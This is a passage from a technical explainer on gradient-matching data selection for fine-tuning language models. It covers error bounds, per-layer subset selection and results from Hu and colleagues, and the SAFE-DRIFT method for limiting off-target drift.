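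More freedom in choosing the weights makes it easier to fit such errors. When GRAD-MATCH refits all its weights after each selection, it can favour examples whose random fluctuations happen to cancel those in the target. Wang and colleagues attribute to this the worse results of GRAD-MATCH, which weights its examples, than of LESS, which does not, in all four comparisons. But GRAD-MATCH also lacks their non-negativity requirement and Adam's rescaling, and no experiment changed only the refitting.

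A closer fit is safer when the target gradient comes from more data. In Deng and colleagues' ALFWorld experiment, the target was the average gradient of all 10,000 examples in the pool. Models trained on the selected examples became more accurate as the algorithm reduced the residual over its first five rounds.

Matching the gradient of a full dataset more closely does not guarantee a better model. Balles and colleagues used orthogonal matching pursuit to select and weight examples from each batch, with the batch's average gradient as the target. Before training, the selected examples matched the full dataset's gradient better than random examples did on three image datasets. But across four image tasks and one text task, training on the selected examples did not consistently produce more accurate models than training on random ones.

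## How matching error changes the model's updates

The matching problem came from an upper bound on the target loss, and the same bound limits the harm from an imperfect match. Hu and colleagues use it to relate an update's error to the model's progress, first in a single step and then over a training run.

### The descent lemma

Let u be the direction of an update, such as the average gradient g_S of the selected examples. Its *mean squared error*, MSE(u), is the expected value of ‖u − g*‖² over the random draws of candidates and target examples, where g* is the true target gradient. The matching error is instead the squared distance to the estimate ĝ. The developer can compute the matching error but not the MSE, because g* is unknown.

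If the target loss L* is β-smooth and the learning rate η is at most 1/β, the *descent lemma* states that

expected L*(θ − ηu) ≤ L*(θ) − (η/2)(‖g*‖² − MSE(u))

The proof starts from the smoothness bound behind the matching problem, in which curvature adds at most (βη²/2)‖u‖² to the loss. Since βη is at most 1, this is at most (η/2)‖u‖². The terms that contain u then combine into a squared distance:

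−η⟨g*, u⟩ + (η/2)‖u‖² = (η/2)‖u − g*‖² − (η/2)‖g*‖²

Taking the expected value of both sides gives the lemma.

A step therefore lowers the expected loss whenever the error is smaller than ‖g*‖². A zero update has an error of ‖g*‖², so the lemma guarantees progress only if the selected subset matches the target gradient better than a zero update does.

If the loss in the five-candidate example is L* = ½‖θ‖² and training starts at θ = (1, 1), the initial loss is 1, the target gradient is (1, 1) and β is 1. A step of size 1 on subset S moves the parameters to (1, 1) − g_S, where the loss is half the squared distance between g_S and the target gradient. For the top-k pair, {A, B}, the squared distance is 4.06, so the loss rises from 1 to 2.03. A step on the best pair, {B, C}, instead lowers the loss to 0.03, and a step on all five candidates lowers it to 0.41.

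The lemma is much less informative about short steps because its proof discards a term, (η/2)(1 − βη)‖u‖², that is zero at η = 1/β but can outweigh the others when η is small. With {A, B} and a step size of 0.1, the lemma's upper bound is a 0.10 increase in loss, but the loss actually falls by 0.24. The loss can therefore fall even when the matching error is too large for the lemma to guarantee it.

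### Two sources of error

An update can miss g* because no available subset has an average gradient near it, or because noise in ĝ leads the developer to choose the wrong subset. In the earlier example, the true gradient is (0.7, 1.2) and the estimate is (1, 1), so the developer chooses {B, C}, with an error of 0.3425, instead of {C, D}. Even {C, D}, the closest pair, has an error of 0.0425, so that much is unavoidable. The remaining 0.30 comes from the noise.

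Hu and colleagues define *bias* as the expected squared distance from g* to the nearest available update. When the candidates are a random batch, this includes variation from which examples were drawn. Statisticians would usually count that variation as variance, but Hu and colleagues count it as bias because a larger target set would not remove it.

A larger budget can increase or decrease the bias. In the example, with (1, 1) as the true gradient, the smallest possible error is 0.25 for one candidate, 0.0625 for two, 0.056 for three, 0.53 for four and 0.82 for all five. Budgets of two and three each allow ten subsets, while a budget of five allows only one.

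### Noise that can change the choice

Write ξ for the noise in the target gradient, ĝ − g*. When the developer compares two available updates u and v, the difference in their matching errors is

‖u − ĝ‖² − ‖v − ĝ‖² = ‖u − g*‖² − ‖v − g*‖² − 2⟨u − v, ξ⟩

The noise affects the choice only through its inner product with u − v. Noise perpendicular to u − v changes both matching errors by the same amount.

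The average gradient of {B, C} minus that of {C, D} is (0.75, −0.25). The squared distance from the true gradient is 0.30 larger for {B, C}, so the noise reverses the ranking if its inner product with (0.75, −0.25) exceeds 0.15. The noise here is (0.3, −0.2), so the inner product is 0.275 and the ranking reverses. Noise in the direction (0.25, 0.75) is perpendicular to the difference, so it would not change the ranking of these two pairs however large it was.

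The *exposed variance* is the expected squared length of the part of ξ that lies in the space spanned by all such differences. Hu and colleagues prove that the update with the smallest matching error satisfies

√MSE ≤ √bias + 2√(exposed variance)

To see why, let ζ be the exposed part of the noise and let u† be the available update nearest to g*. The developer chooses the update u nearest to ĝ, which is also the one nearest to g* + ζ, because the rest of the noise does not affect the choice. So u is at least as close to g* + ζ as u† is. Moving from g* + ζ back to g* changes each distance by at most ‖ζ‖, and therefore

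‖u − g*‖ ≤ ‖u† − g*‖ + 2‖ζ‖

The factor of two arises because noise can make the chosen update look better than it is and the best one look worse. In the example, the bound on the distance is 0.93, and the actual distance is 0.59.

With n candidates, every difference between subset averages is a combination of the n − 1 vectors g_i − g_1, so the differences span at most n − 1 directions, however many parameters the model has. If the noise from a single target example has variance at most σ² in any direction, the exposed variance with m target examples is at most (n − 1)σ²/m. In the question-answering experiments of Hu and colleagues, the LoRA matrices have about 5.6 million parameters, but a batch of eight candidates exposes the update to noise in at most seven directions.

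A large pool offers less protection against matching noise. For full LoRA gradients and a pool of 270,000 candidates, the number of directions in the bound rises to 269,999. Hu and colleagues also prove a version that uses 2 ln N + 2 instead when that is smaller, where N is the number of possible subsets. For a subset of 13,500 examples, 2 ln N + 2 is about 107,000, still about 15,000 times the number for a batch of eight. These are upper limits, and the noise may be small in most directions. But they imply that searching a whole pool makes it easier to match both g* and the noise. Giving each layer its own subset has a similar effect.

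The exposed variance falls in proportion to 1/m. If the bias is zero, the bound on the MSE falls at the same rate. Otherwise, the bound on the part of the error caused by noise eventually falls only in proportion to 1/√m, because squaring the inequality produces a product of the two square roots. This slower rate is a worst case for subsets that are almost equally good. When the best subset is better than the others by a clear margin, the probability of choosing another one falls exponentially with m.

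### Training on everything or on the target set alone

For two extreme strategies, the error has an exact formula. Let tr(Σ) be the expected squared distance between a single example's gradient and the average gradient of its distribution. If the developer trains on a whole batch of n pool examples, with g_pool as the average gradient of the pool, the error is

‖g_pool − g*‖² + tr(Σ_pool)/n

If the developer trains on m target examples alone, it is

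tr(Σ*)/m

The target set alone therefore gives the better update once m exceeds tr(Σ*) divided by the error of training on the pool.

Suppose the model in the five-candidate example has 1,000 parameters. The target gradient is (1, 1) in the first two, and both the target and candidate gradients are zero in the rest. The noise in one target example's gradient has a variance of 0.02 in each parameter, so tr(Σ*) is 20. Only the noise in the first two parameters can affect the choice of a pair, so the exposed variance is 0.04/m. The table gives the mean squared error of each strategy, assuming normally distributed noise.

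| Target examples | Target set alone | All five candidates | Best-matching pair | Upper bound for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.82 | 0.096 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.82 | 0.066 | 0.20 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 0.82 | 0.063 | 0.12 |
| 25 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.063 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.063 | 0.084 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.063 | 0.073 |

With the same quadratic loss, the expected loss after a step of size 1 is half the error in each case. Training on a single target example would raise the loss from 1 to 10. Training on the target set alone overtakes training on the full pool at 25 target examples, but it overtakes training on the best-matching pair only beyond 320. If the developer instead trained on random batches of eight from this pool, sampling would add 3.88/8 to the pool's error, for a total of 1.3. The target set would then overtake the pool at 16 examples.

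The example favours selection because the candidates can reproduce the target gradient almost exactly. Suppose the target gradient also had a component of squared length 1 in the other 998 parameters. No subset could reproduce that component, so the errors of the pair and the full pool would both rise by 1. The target set would then need 11 examples to have a smaller error than the full pool, and 19 to have a smaller error than the pair.

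A developer can estimate both tr(Σ*) and ‖g*‖² from gradient lengths. Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenGNS*, use a method based on the fact that the average gradient of B examples has an expected squared length of

‖g*‖² + tr(Σ*)/B

Measuring this length at two batch sizes gives two equations for the two unknowns. In the example, the expected squared length is 22 for single gradients and 3.25 for averages of 16, so the developer can recover the values 20 and 2. The measurements are noisy, so Aach and colleagues smooth them over many training steps, which is harder to do with one small target set.

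The ratio tr(Σ*)/‖g*‖², which is 10 here, is the *gradient noise scale*. For a step of size 1/β on the target examples alone, the descent lemma guarantees progress only if the number of examples exceeds this ratio. Aach and colleagues measured noise scales of up to a million tokens when pre-training language models, which is about 2,000 texts of 512 tokens. The noise scale may be very different for fine-tuning on a narrow task. A smaller learning rate reduces the number of examples needed per step, provided each step uses new ones, because the noise then averages out over many steps.

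### From one step to a whole run

An error of 0.5 still allows progress when the target gradient has a squared length of 2, but the lemma promises nothing once the squared length has fallen to 0.1. Over a whole run, the error has to shrink along with the gradient. Hu and colleagues formulate this as a *coverage condition*, which must hold at every step:

√bias + 2√(exposed variance) ≤ q‖g*‖ + φ

Here q is a constant below 1, and φ is the part of the error that remains when the target gradient is zero. If φ is zero, each step keeps at least a fraction 1 − q² of the decrease that the lemma guarantees for the exact target gradient. For q = 0.5, this is 75 per cent.

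If φ is positive, the lemma guarantees progress only while ‖g*‖ is greater than φ/(1 − q). For q = 0.5 and φ = 0.1, the guarantee ends when the gradient's length reaches 0.2, or a squared length of 0.04. Hu and colleagues prove that over T steps, with constant η and φ, the average expected squared length of the target gradient is at most

4Δ/((1 − q²)ηT) + 2(1 + q²)φ²/(1 − q²)²

where Δ is the gap between the initial target loss and its lowest possible value. The first term disappears as training continues. The second is a floor, 0.044 in this case, below which the theorem cannot guarantee that the average will fall.

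Such floors can occur in training itself, not just in the proof. Ajalloeian and Stich (2020) show in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients* that gradient descent with a bias that does not shrink is guaranteed only to reach a neighbourhood of the solution. For instance, if every update equals the target gradient plus (0.1, 0), training settles where the target gradient is (−0.1, 0), and further steps will not bring that gradient to zero.

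Data selection can easily produce a floor because the candidates' gradients may not be zero at the parameters that are best for the target. Suppose the model in the five-candidate example has reached the minimum of the target loss and the candidates' gradients have not changed. The pair whose average gradient is nearest to zero is {C, E}, at (−0.5, 0), and a step of size 1 on it raises the loss from 0 to 0.125. If the weights didn't have to add up to one, the developer could avoid this step by setting them all to zero.

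Convergence is exact when φ is zero. The average expected squared length of the target gradient is then at most 2Δ/(η(1 − q²)T), and the gradient tends to zero with probability one. To show that the loss also reaches its minimum, Hu and colleagues add the *Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition*. It requires that ‖g*‖² is always at least 2μ times the gap between the current loss and the lowest possible loss, for some positive μ, so the slope can vanish only at a minimum. The expected gap then shrinks at every step by a factor of at most

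1 − μη(1 − q²)

With μη = 0.1 and q = 0.5, this factor is 0.925, so less than a tenth of the initial gap remains after 30 steps.

φ is zero only if the bias and the exposed noise both shrink to zero along with the target gradient. Hu and colleagues warn against assuming this just because a model is large. Even if φ is zero, the guarantee requires q to stay below 1, which may take many target examples per step. For a batch of eight candidates, suppose the bias is a quarter of ‖g*‖² and the noise of one target example has a variance of ‖g*‖²/100 in each exposed direction. Two target examples per step are then enough for the guarantee. If the variance is instead ‖g*‖², it takes more than 112. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so training may converge with fewer.

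### How well the assumptions fit practice

Hu and colleagues assume that the target loss is smooth without testing this. They also don't measure β, so it is unclear whether the learning rates in their experiments are below 1/β, or how far below. This matters because the descent lemma gives little information about learning rates far below 1/β.

Their use of AdamW also means that u is not the actual step. *OPUS* (2026) raises the same objection to many online selection methods that score plain gradients. In the earlier example where Adam halves the first entry and doubles the second, {B, C} would leave the loss at 0.57 instead of 0.03. Momentum adds to the discrepancy because, with a typical β₁ of 0.9, only a tenth of the running average comes from the current subset.

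The descent lemma still holds despite this objection because it applies to any update, including Adam's, if u is the actual change in the parameters divided by −η. The bound on the MSE no longer holds, since it requires u to be the available update nearest to ĝ. Hu and colleagues suggest matching Adam's step to the target with a frozen rescaling, as Wang and colleagues do, but leave this for future work. Jung and colleagues point out that a fixed rescaling of the current gradients would still not reproduce Adam's full path.

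The theorems also assume that each step draws new target examples from the whole target distribution. In the question-answering experiments, each step used one example from a fixed set of 16, so the theorems apply to the average loss on those 16 examples, not to the loss on the task. Drawing more of them per step would reduce the noise around their average gradient but would not bring that average closer to g*. With the noise level in the table above, the average gradient of 16 examples has a squared error of 1.25.

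Training on the 16 target examples alone shows how much this can matter. The next table gives the final perplexity (lower is better) on 500 held-out target examples for Llama-3.2-1B with LoRA. The runs on the 16 examples alone either lasted as long as the other runs or stopped after 50 steps, when held-out perplexity was near its lowest.

| Target task | Whole batch from the pool | Top-k half of the batch | Target set alone, full run | Target set alone, 50 steps |
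|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 5.72 | 5.19 | 289.66 | 12.21 |
| TyDiQA | 3.50 | 2.19 | 1.85 | 1.75 |
| Natural Questions | 13.55 | 12.29 | 168.40 | 32.92 |
| SQuAD, without the passages | 71.49 | 31.11 | 463.25 | 48.10 |

On three of the four tasks, a model trained on the target examples memorised them, and its held-out perplexity rose enormously. Selecting half of each pool batch gave lower perplexity than using the whole batch on all four tasks. On dialogue summaries, however, the model trained for 50 steps on the target set scored 32.8 for word overlap with reference summaries, compared with 22.7 for the model trained on selected data. Hu and colleagues attribute this to answer style, which a few examples can teach.

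Gradient noise may also change during training. *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) reports that gradient noise in pre-training grows as the parameters move away from their starting values, and proposes larger batches as training continues. If the same happens in fine-tuning, a target set large enough for the first steps may be too small later. The effect could be weaker, since fine-tuning usually moves the parameters much less than pre-training.

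Finally, the theorems assume that the developer finds the subset with the smallest matching error, while the question-answering experiments use the top-k rule. The proof extends to approximate rules, but if the chosen subset's matching error exceeds the smallest possible one by δ, the bound on the distance to g* grows by √δ. For {A, B} in the five-candidate example, δ is 4, so even with a perfect target estimate, the bound rises from 0.25 to 2.25. This is greater than the length of the target gradient, so the bound no longer guarantees any progress.

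## Choosing a separate subset for each layer

The methods described so far update every part of the model with the same selected examples. Hu and colleagues instead divide the parameters into groups, such as the layers of the network, and choose k examples separately for each group. From a batch of eight candidates, they might update one layer with examples 1, 4, 5 and 8 and the next layer with examples 2, 4, 6 and 7.

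### How the matching problem splits

A squared distance is a sum over parameters, so it is also a sum over groups. If S_p is the subset for group p, and the superscript (p) marks the part of a gradient that belongs to that group, the matching error is

Σ_p ‖g_{S_p}^(p) − ĝ^(p)‖²

Each term depends on only one subset, so the developer can minimise the terms one at a time. Choosing four of eight examples for each of 224 groups gives about 10⁴¹³ possible combinations of subsets, but the developer can find the best one by checking 70 subsets for each group, or 15,680 in total. The smallest possible error cannot be higher than with a shared subset, because the developer could still give every group the same examples.

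In the five-candidate example, suppose the two parameters are two separate layers. Selecting A and E for the first layer gives gradients of 3 and −1, which average to 1. Selecting B and C for the second gives gradients of 0 and 2, which also average to 1. The combined update is (1, 1) and the matching error is zero, compared with 0.0625 for the best shared pair. E's gradient opposes the target in both layers, but it is useful in the first because it offsets A's gradient, which is too large.

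The top-k rule improves much less. For the first layer it still selects A and B, and their average of 2.75 is far too large. For the second layer it selects C and D, which average 1.25. The error falls from 4.06 to 3.13, and all of the improvement is in the second layer.

With top-k, separate subsets can make the match worse. If the budget is three, a shared ranking keeps A, B and C, with an error of 0.81. Separate rankings keep A, B and D for the first layer, which raises the total error to 1.39. The guarantee that the error cannot rise applies only to exact selection, but the experiments below use top-k.

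### One layer decides the shared ranking

Hu and colleagues tested whether layers differ in practice by recording every candidate's score in every layer while training Llama-3.2-1B normally. The model has 16 transformer blocks with seven linear layers each. Four are the query, key, value and output projections of the attention mechanism, which combines information from different positions in the text. The other three, the gate, up and down projections, process each position separately.

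Because an example's total score is a sum over layers, a layer with very large scores can determine the shared ranking. For each of four combinations of pool and target task, one down projection in the first or second block had scores 22 to 38 times as large as the next-largest layer type in the same block. That layer's scores had a rank correlation of 0.88 to 0.94 with the shared ranking. The query and key projections, which make up 32 of the 112 layers, had average correlations of at most 0.22. A shared subset therefore trains the query and key projections on examples that suit the down projection instead.

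For a plain gradient step, summing the scores gives each layer the right weight even when one layer dominates, because a layer with larger scores contributes more to the predicted drop in the target loss. But these runs use AdamW, which rescales updates and so moves layers with small gradients much further than a plain gradient step would. The scores therefore understate how much the choice of examples matters for those layers.

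### Question answering with Llama-3.2-1B

Hu and colleagues compared ranking the candidates once for the whole model with ranking them separately for each layer. They used the question-answering experiments described earlier, which have 16 target examples and keep the top four of eight candidates at each step. Every run made one pass through its pool, which took about 865 to 2,600 steps. The table gives the results with LoRA, averaged over five seeds. Scores measure how much the model's answers overlap with reference answers, from 0 to 100.

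| Training data | Dialogue summaries | TyDiQA | Natural Questions | SQuAD, without the passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole batch from the pool | 22.4 | 4.9 | 12.7 | 9.0 |
| One shared subset | 22.7 | 13.7 | 13.5 | 9.1 |
| A subset per layer | 29.3 | 48.3 | 14.0 | 10.0 |
| Target set alone, 50 steps | 32.8 | 51.1 | 9.3 | 8.7 |

On TyDiQA, separate subsets raised the score from 13.7 to 48.3, but training on the 16 target examples alone did at least as well, and it did better on dialogue summaries. These results did not depend on stopping after 50 steps, since a full-length run on the target set scored 51.8 on TyDiQA and 30.9 on summaries.

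In both tasks, the prompt contains the information the model needs, and the reference answer is short. Models trained on the pool tend to answer in paragraphs, so even a correct answer overlaps little with the reference. These scores therefore depend largely on answer style, and Hu and colleagues attribute part of the gain from selection to keeping the shortest pool examples. Xia and colleagues had already found with LESS that the inner product favours short responses. None of the controls simply kept the shortest responses, so it is unclear how much of the gain on TyDiQA requires comparing gradients.

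The last two tasks are closed-book, so the model has to answer from memory. A few target examples can't supply the missing knowledge, and training on them alone did worse than training on the whole pool. Separate subsets scored highest on both tasks, but beat a shared subset by only 0.5 and 0.9 points. Yang, Du and colleagues saw a similar limit in reinforcement learning. Training on the target set raised accuracy on the competition that supplied the target problems, but the improvement didn't carry over to other tests as it did with problems selected by GradAlign.

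Separate subsets also let more of the target gradient's noise into the update. For a batch of eight candidates, using 224 groups raises the limit on the number of exposed directions from seven to 1,568. The LoRA runs show signs of this extra noise. On dialogue summaries and Natural Questions, held-out perplexity with separate subsets fell below the lowest value any other method reached after about a fifth of the run. It then rose above the perplexity with a shared subset, while perplexity on the 16 target examples kept falling. All the methods used the same learning rate and number of steps, so separate subsets would probably have compared better in a shorter run.

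This late overfitting may depend on the training settings. When Hu and colleagues trained all the parameters instead of using LoRA, separate subsets gave the lowest final perplexity of the pool-based methods on all four tasks. *dattri-LLM* (2026), which describes a software library for measuring the influence of training data, repeats the experiment on dialogue summaries with three seeds. There, separate subsets gave the lowest final perplexity with both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

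Scores from full fine-tuning follow the same order as those from LoRA, but the gains are smaller. On TyDiQA, the whole batch scored 3.5, a shared subset 8.8 and separate subsets 32.7. A third training method compresses each gradient before the update. With this method, separate subsets still helped on dialogue summaries and TyDiQA but did slightly worse than the whole batch on both closed-book tasks.

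### Group size, compression and rescaling

Groups can also be larger than a layer. Hu and colleagues tried one group per transformer block, and also separate groups for each block's attention and feed-forward parts. They scored the examples both exactly and with gradients compressed to 4,096 numbers per layer. LoRA trains two matrices for each linear layer, and the finest division puts each matrix in its own group.

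| Groups | Summaries, exact | Summaries, compressed | TyDiQA, exact | TyDiQA, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (whole model) | 22.7 | 22.3 | 13.7 | 12.8 |
| 16 (blocks) | 25.9 | 23.0 | 33.5 | 25.8 |
| 32 (half-blocks) | 28.3 | 24.7 | 42.2 | 29.0 |
| 224 (LoRA matrices) | 29.3 | 29.2 | 48.3 | 46.9 |

With exact scores, results on these two tasks improved with every finer division, and most of the gain on TyDiQA came from the first two divisions. On the closed-book tasks, the intermediate divisions made no consistent difference.

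Compression hardly affects a shared subset, because its errors partly cancel when the developer adds up the scores of all the layers. In a check on 26 batches, compressed scores had a correlation of 0.89 with the exact scores for single layers and 0.96 when summed across layers. The larger errors for single layers would explain why compression halved the TyDiQA score of separate subsets under full fine-tuning, from 32.7 to 16.3, but not the LoRA results, where compression lowered the score by 13 points with 32 groups and by less than two with 224. Compressing to 262,144 numbers per layer raised the single-layer correlation to 0.99, but Hu and colleagues did not train models on subsets chosen with those scores.

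Rescaling is a simpler way to keep one layer from dominating the sum, but all layers still have to use the same examples. Hu and colleagues divided each layer's scores by their average absolute value before adding them up and selecting one shared subset. In the five-candidate example, this selects A and C, with a matching error of 0.25, and works better than separate top-k rankings. It helped much less in the experiments. With compressed scores and LoRA, rescaling raised the result on dialogue summaries from 22.3 to 24.0, compared with 29.2 for separate subsets, and lowered the TyDiQA score from 12.8 to 10.5.

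Other work also suggests that it is not critical which layer is used to choose the subset. Zhang and colleagues ranked examples using only the output layer's gradients and trained models about as good as those from full gradients. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) proposes measuring the layers and choosing one whose Adam updates are large and change little when an example is reworded. Both approaches then train the whole model on a single subset, so all layers must still share the same examples, unlike with separate subsets.

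Hu and colleagues also tested whether the gains came merely from training on half of each batch. Random subsets, whether shared across layers or drawn separately for each, scored within about three points of training on the whole batch in every setting, so the gains depend on the target scores. On TyDiQA with LoRA, for example, the shared subsets scored 3.9 and the separate ones 6.0, compared with 4.9 for the whole batch.

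### Instruction following and mathematics

A second set of experiments used a stronger model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with full fine-tuning, pools of 32,000 examples and 32 target examples. Three pools came from the Dolci instruction collection: one of general instructions, one of reasoning problems and one mixed. The fourth came from another collection, Tulu 3. The targets were either prompts with precise formatting constraints or mathematics problems. The next table shows percentage accuracy on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows such constraints, and on MATH500, a set of competition problems.

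| Pool | Test | Whole batch | Shared subset | Subset per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolci, instructions | IFEval | 42.7 | 44.5 | 44.1 |
| Dolci, mixed | IFEval | 40.9 | 41.8 | 41.7 |
| Tulu 3 | IFEval | 32.5 | 35.3 | 35.3 |
| Dolci, reasoning | MATH500 | 63.6 | 64.4 | 62.8 |
| Dolci, mixed | MATH500 | 64.2 | 64.2 | 63.9 |
| Tulu 3 | MATH500 | 57.1 | 58.3 | 60.6 |
| Dolci, reasoning, with curated targets | MATH500 | 63.6 | 64.0 | 65.1 |

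The gains are far smaller than on TyDiQA, and separate subsets clearly beat a shared one in only two of the seven rows. Selection helped most with Tulu 3, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the target skill being rare in the pool. This explanation fits instruction following, since only about 3 per cent of the Tulu 3 examples have precise constraints, but it fits mathematics less well, since mathematics makes up about 36 per cent of the pool. The model trained on all of Tulu 3 also had the lowest baseline scores, which left more room for improvement.

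Part of the IFEval gain may come from familiar wording, because the source of the target examples contains IFEval's constraint templates word for word. On IFBench, which uses new types of constraint, separate subsets raised accuracy with Tulu 3 only from 16.2 to 16.4 per cent. With the mixed pool, both kinds of selection lowered accuracy.

In mathematics, the quality of the target set mattered. The ordinary targets came from the same sources as the pool's problems. Hu and colleagues also made a curated set by having a larger model solve other problems eight times each and keeping the shortest correct solution to each. With the reasoning pool, switching to the curated targets changed the effect of using separate subsets from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 1.5. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of simpler word problems, rose from 79.9 to 81.0 per cent.

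The comparison between the methods also depends on how many candidates are kept. Keeping two of the eight candidates instead of four raised the shared subset's MATH500 accuracy with Tulu 3 from 58.3 to 60.2 per cent, almost the same as the 60.6 per cent for separate subsets. Varying the target set from 16 to 128 examples had no consistent effect, although each step used only one target example whatever the size of the set.

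### Time and memory

Training with separate subsets takes about as long as training with a shared one. In the timing tests described earlier, with eight candidates per step, a training step for Llama-3.2-3B took 1,375 milliseconds with separate subsets, 1,382 with a shared subset and 1,397 without selection. With two candidates per step, the single target example adds relatively more work, and separate subsets made steps 21 to 47 per cent longer, depending on the model.

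Peak memory for Llama-3.2-3B rose from 37.9 to 40.5 gigabytes with either kind of selection, because of the extra target example. Their memory use differs when the developer uses *activation checkpointing*, which saves memory by discarding intermediate values during the forward pass and recomputing them later. With separate subsets, the developer can choose a layer's examples as soon as the backward pass reaches it, then release that layer's values. Choosing a shared subset requires scores from all the layers, so their values have to be kept until then. For a 1.1-billion-parameter model, peak memory with checkpointing was 10.3 gigabytes for ordinary training and for separate subsets, but 12.4 for a shared subset. A second pass through the model avoids this extra memory, but it made each step take 38 to 85 per cent longer than in ordinary training.

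### Selection without a selected dataset

When each layer is trained on a separate subset, no single list of selected examples would reproduce the result. An example changes the model if it ranks in the top half for any one of 224 groups, so nearly every candidate probably affects some part of the model. The developer therefore can't inspect the chosen data as a dataset, reuse it for another model or license only the examples that were needed.

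Weighting the examples unequally would not restore such a list. A weighted sum of eight gradients multiplies each gradient by the same number in every layer, whereas separate subsets can include an example in one layer and omit it from the next. Over several steps, the update may not follow the gradient of any loss. For example, consider a model with one parameter, x, in its first layer and one, y, in its second. The first layer always trains on an example with loss ½(x + y)², and the second on one with loss ½(x − y)². The combined gradient is (x + y, y − x). If this were the gradient of a single loss, the derivative of the first entry with respect to y would equal the derivative of the second with respect to x. These derivatives are 1 and −1, so no dataset, however weighted, has a loss with this gradient.

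An earlier method, *Gradient Routing* (2024), also controls which data change which parts of a network. The developer decides where the model should store what it learns and masks the gradients accordingly during the backward pass, usually by broad category. For instance, material that the model should later forget might be confined to one region. With separate subsets, the data for each layer are instead chosen at each step from the alignment scores, solely to match the target gradient more closely.

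Hu and colleagues therefore treat the pool as a *regulariser*, a constraint that keeps the model from fitting the few target examples too closely, and no longer describe their method as data selection. The method approximates the target set's update using only updates that the pool allows. With a single group, this is the same as selecting a subset of each batch. As the groups get smaller, the constraint weakens and the method gets closer to training on the target set alone.

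## Effects on behaviour outside the target task

The matching objective includes only the candidates' gradients and the target gradient, so a close match does not protect the model's other abilities. A training step on a subset with zero matching error has the same effect as a step on the target set, including any damage to arithmetic, factual knowledge or safety training.

Fine-tuning can greatly lower a model's scores on other tasks, even when the training data comes from the target task itself. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with LoRA on 1,000 examples of a single writing task, such as simplifying text. The average score on six general tests fell by 15.4 points. The 14-billion-parameter model lost 20.9 points and ended slightly below the starting score of the 1.5-billion-parameter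 model.

Jung and colleagues call such unintended changes *off-target drift*. Their SAFE-DRIFT method needs a *reference set* in addition to the pool and the target set. The reference set contains prompts on which the model's behaviour should not change.

### Measuring drift with the Fisher information

Drift is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the original and fine-tuned models, averaged over the reference prompts. For one prompt, the divergence is the average of log p₀(y) − log p(y) over responses y sampled from the original model, where p₀(y) and p(y) are the probabilities that the original and fine-tuned models give to y. It is zero if the two models' probabilities match for every response, and positive otherwise.

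Drift is at its minimum when the parameters have not changed, so its slope there is zero. For a small parameter change Δθ, the leading term is therefore quadratic:

drift ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

F is the *Fisher information*. To estimate it, the developer samples the original model's response to each reference prompt, computes the gradient s of the response's log-probability, and averages the matrices s sᵀ. The quadratic form Δθᵀ F Δθ is the average of ⟨s, Δθ⟩². Since ⟨s, Δθ⟩ is roughly the change in a response's log-probability, an update causes little drift if it hardly changes the probabilities of the original model's responses. The measure doesn't use correct answers to the reference prompts, so it counts improvements as drift too.

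### The best update within a drift budget

SAFE-DRIFT first looks for the parameter change that most reduces the target loss, to first order, within two limits:

maximise −⟨g*, Δθ⟩ subject to ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ ≤ ρ and ‖Δθ‖ ≤ ε

The *drift budget* ρ is the developer's main choice. The limit ε keeps the step short enough for the approximations to hold. With a multiplier for each limit, setting the derivative to zero gives

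g* + σFΔθ + 2μΔθ = 0

If both limits bind, both multipliers are positive. With α = 2μ/σ, the solution is

Δθ* = −ε (F + αI)⁻¹ g* / ‖(F + αI)⁻¹ g*‖

where α takes the value that makes the drift equal to ρ. Multiplying the gradient by F⁻¹ would give the *natural gradient*, which shrinks it most in the directions that affect the reference responses most. Adding αI damps this correction.

In the five-candidate example, the target gradient is (1, 1). Suppose drift is 25 times as sensitive to the first parameter as to the second, so F has 25 and 1 on its diagonal, as in a two-parameter example from Jung and colleagues. Let ε be 0.141, the length of a plain gradient step with learning rate 0.1.

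| Drift budget | α | Update | First-order drop in target loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 or more | no correction | (−0.1, −0.1) | 0.200 |
| 0.032 | 10 | (−0.042, −0.135) | 0.177 |
| 0.011 | 1 | (−0.011, −0.141) | 0.152 |

Cutting the drift by three quarters reduces the target gain by only 11 per cent, because the update can change the second parameter instead of the first. With an unlimited drift budget, the update points along −g*, which is plain target alignment, the principle behind LESS. In this example, a budget of 0.13 is enough to give the same result.

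The budget also limits how much more likely unwanted responses can become. For any set of such responses, the average increase in their probability over the reference prompts is at most the square root of half the drift. A drift of 10⁻⁵ limits the increase to about 0.2 percentage points, while a drift of 1 allows an increase of up to about 71 percentage points.

### Choosing examples that approximate the update

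Training has to use examples from the pool, so the developer can't apply Δθ* directly. SAFE-DRIFT instead looks for the subset whose predicted update is closest to Δθ*, measuring squared distance as vᵀ(F + αI)v rather than vᵀv. It shortlists the best single examples and builds the subset from them by forward greedy selection. To keep the computation manageable, it works with a few hundred directions: those in which the estimated F is largest, plus the main directions of the remaining target and candidate gradients.

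Multiplying out this distance gives an alignment term and a redundancy penalty. Since (F + αI)Δθ* is proportional to −g*, the alignment term is the same as in ordinary matching, with the optimiser's rescaling if the developer includes it. The protection comes from the change in the redundancy penalty, which now counts overlap between gradients most heavily in the directions that affect the reference responses.

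With a drift budget of 0.032 and a step size of 0.1, the method selects {C, D} in the example, whereas ordinary matching selects {B, C}. Target loss drops by 0.175 instead of 0.225, and drift is 0.039 instead of 0.20. The drift still exceeds the budget because no pair reproduces Δθ* exactly. Jung and colleagues point out that the budget limits the ideal update but not the selected subset or the rest of the training run.

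### Entanglement

The target gain the developer must give up depends on *entanglement*, the overlap between the directions that improve the target and those that disturb the reference responses. If the target gradient were (1, 0), it would lie entirely along the sensitive parameter, so every value of α would give the same direction and only a shorter step could reduce the drift. If the target gradient were (0, 1), the full step would cause little drift.

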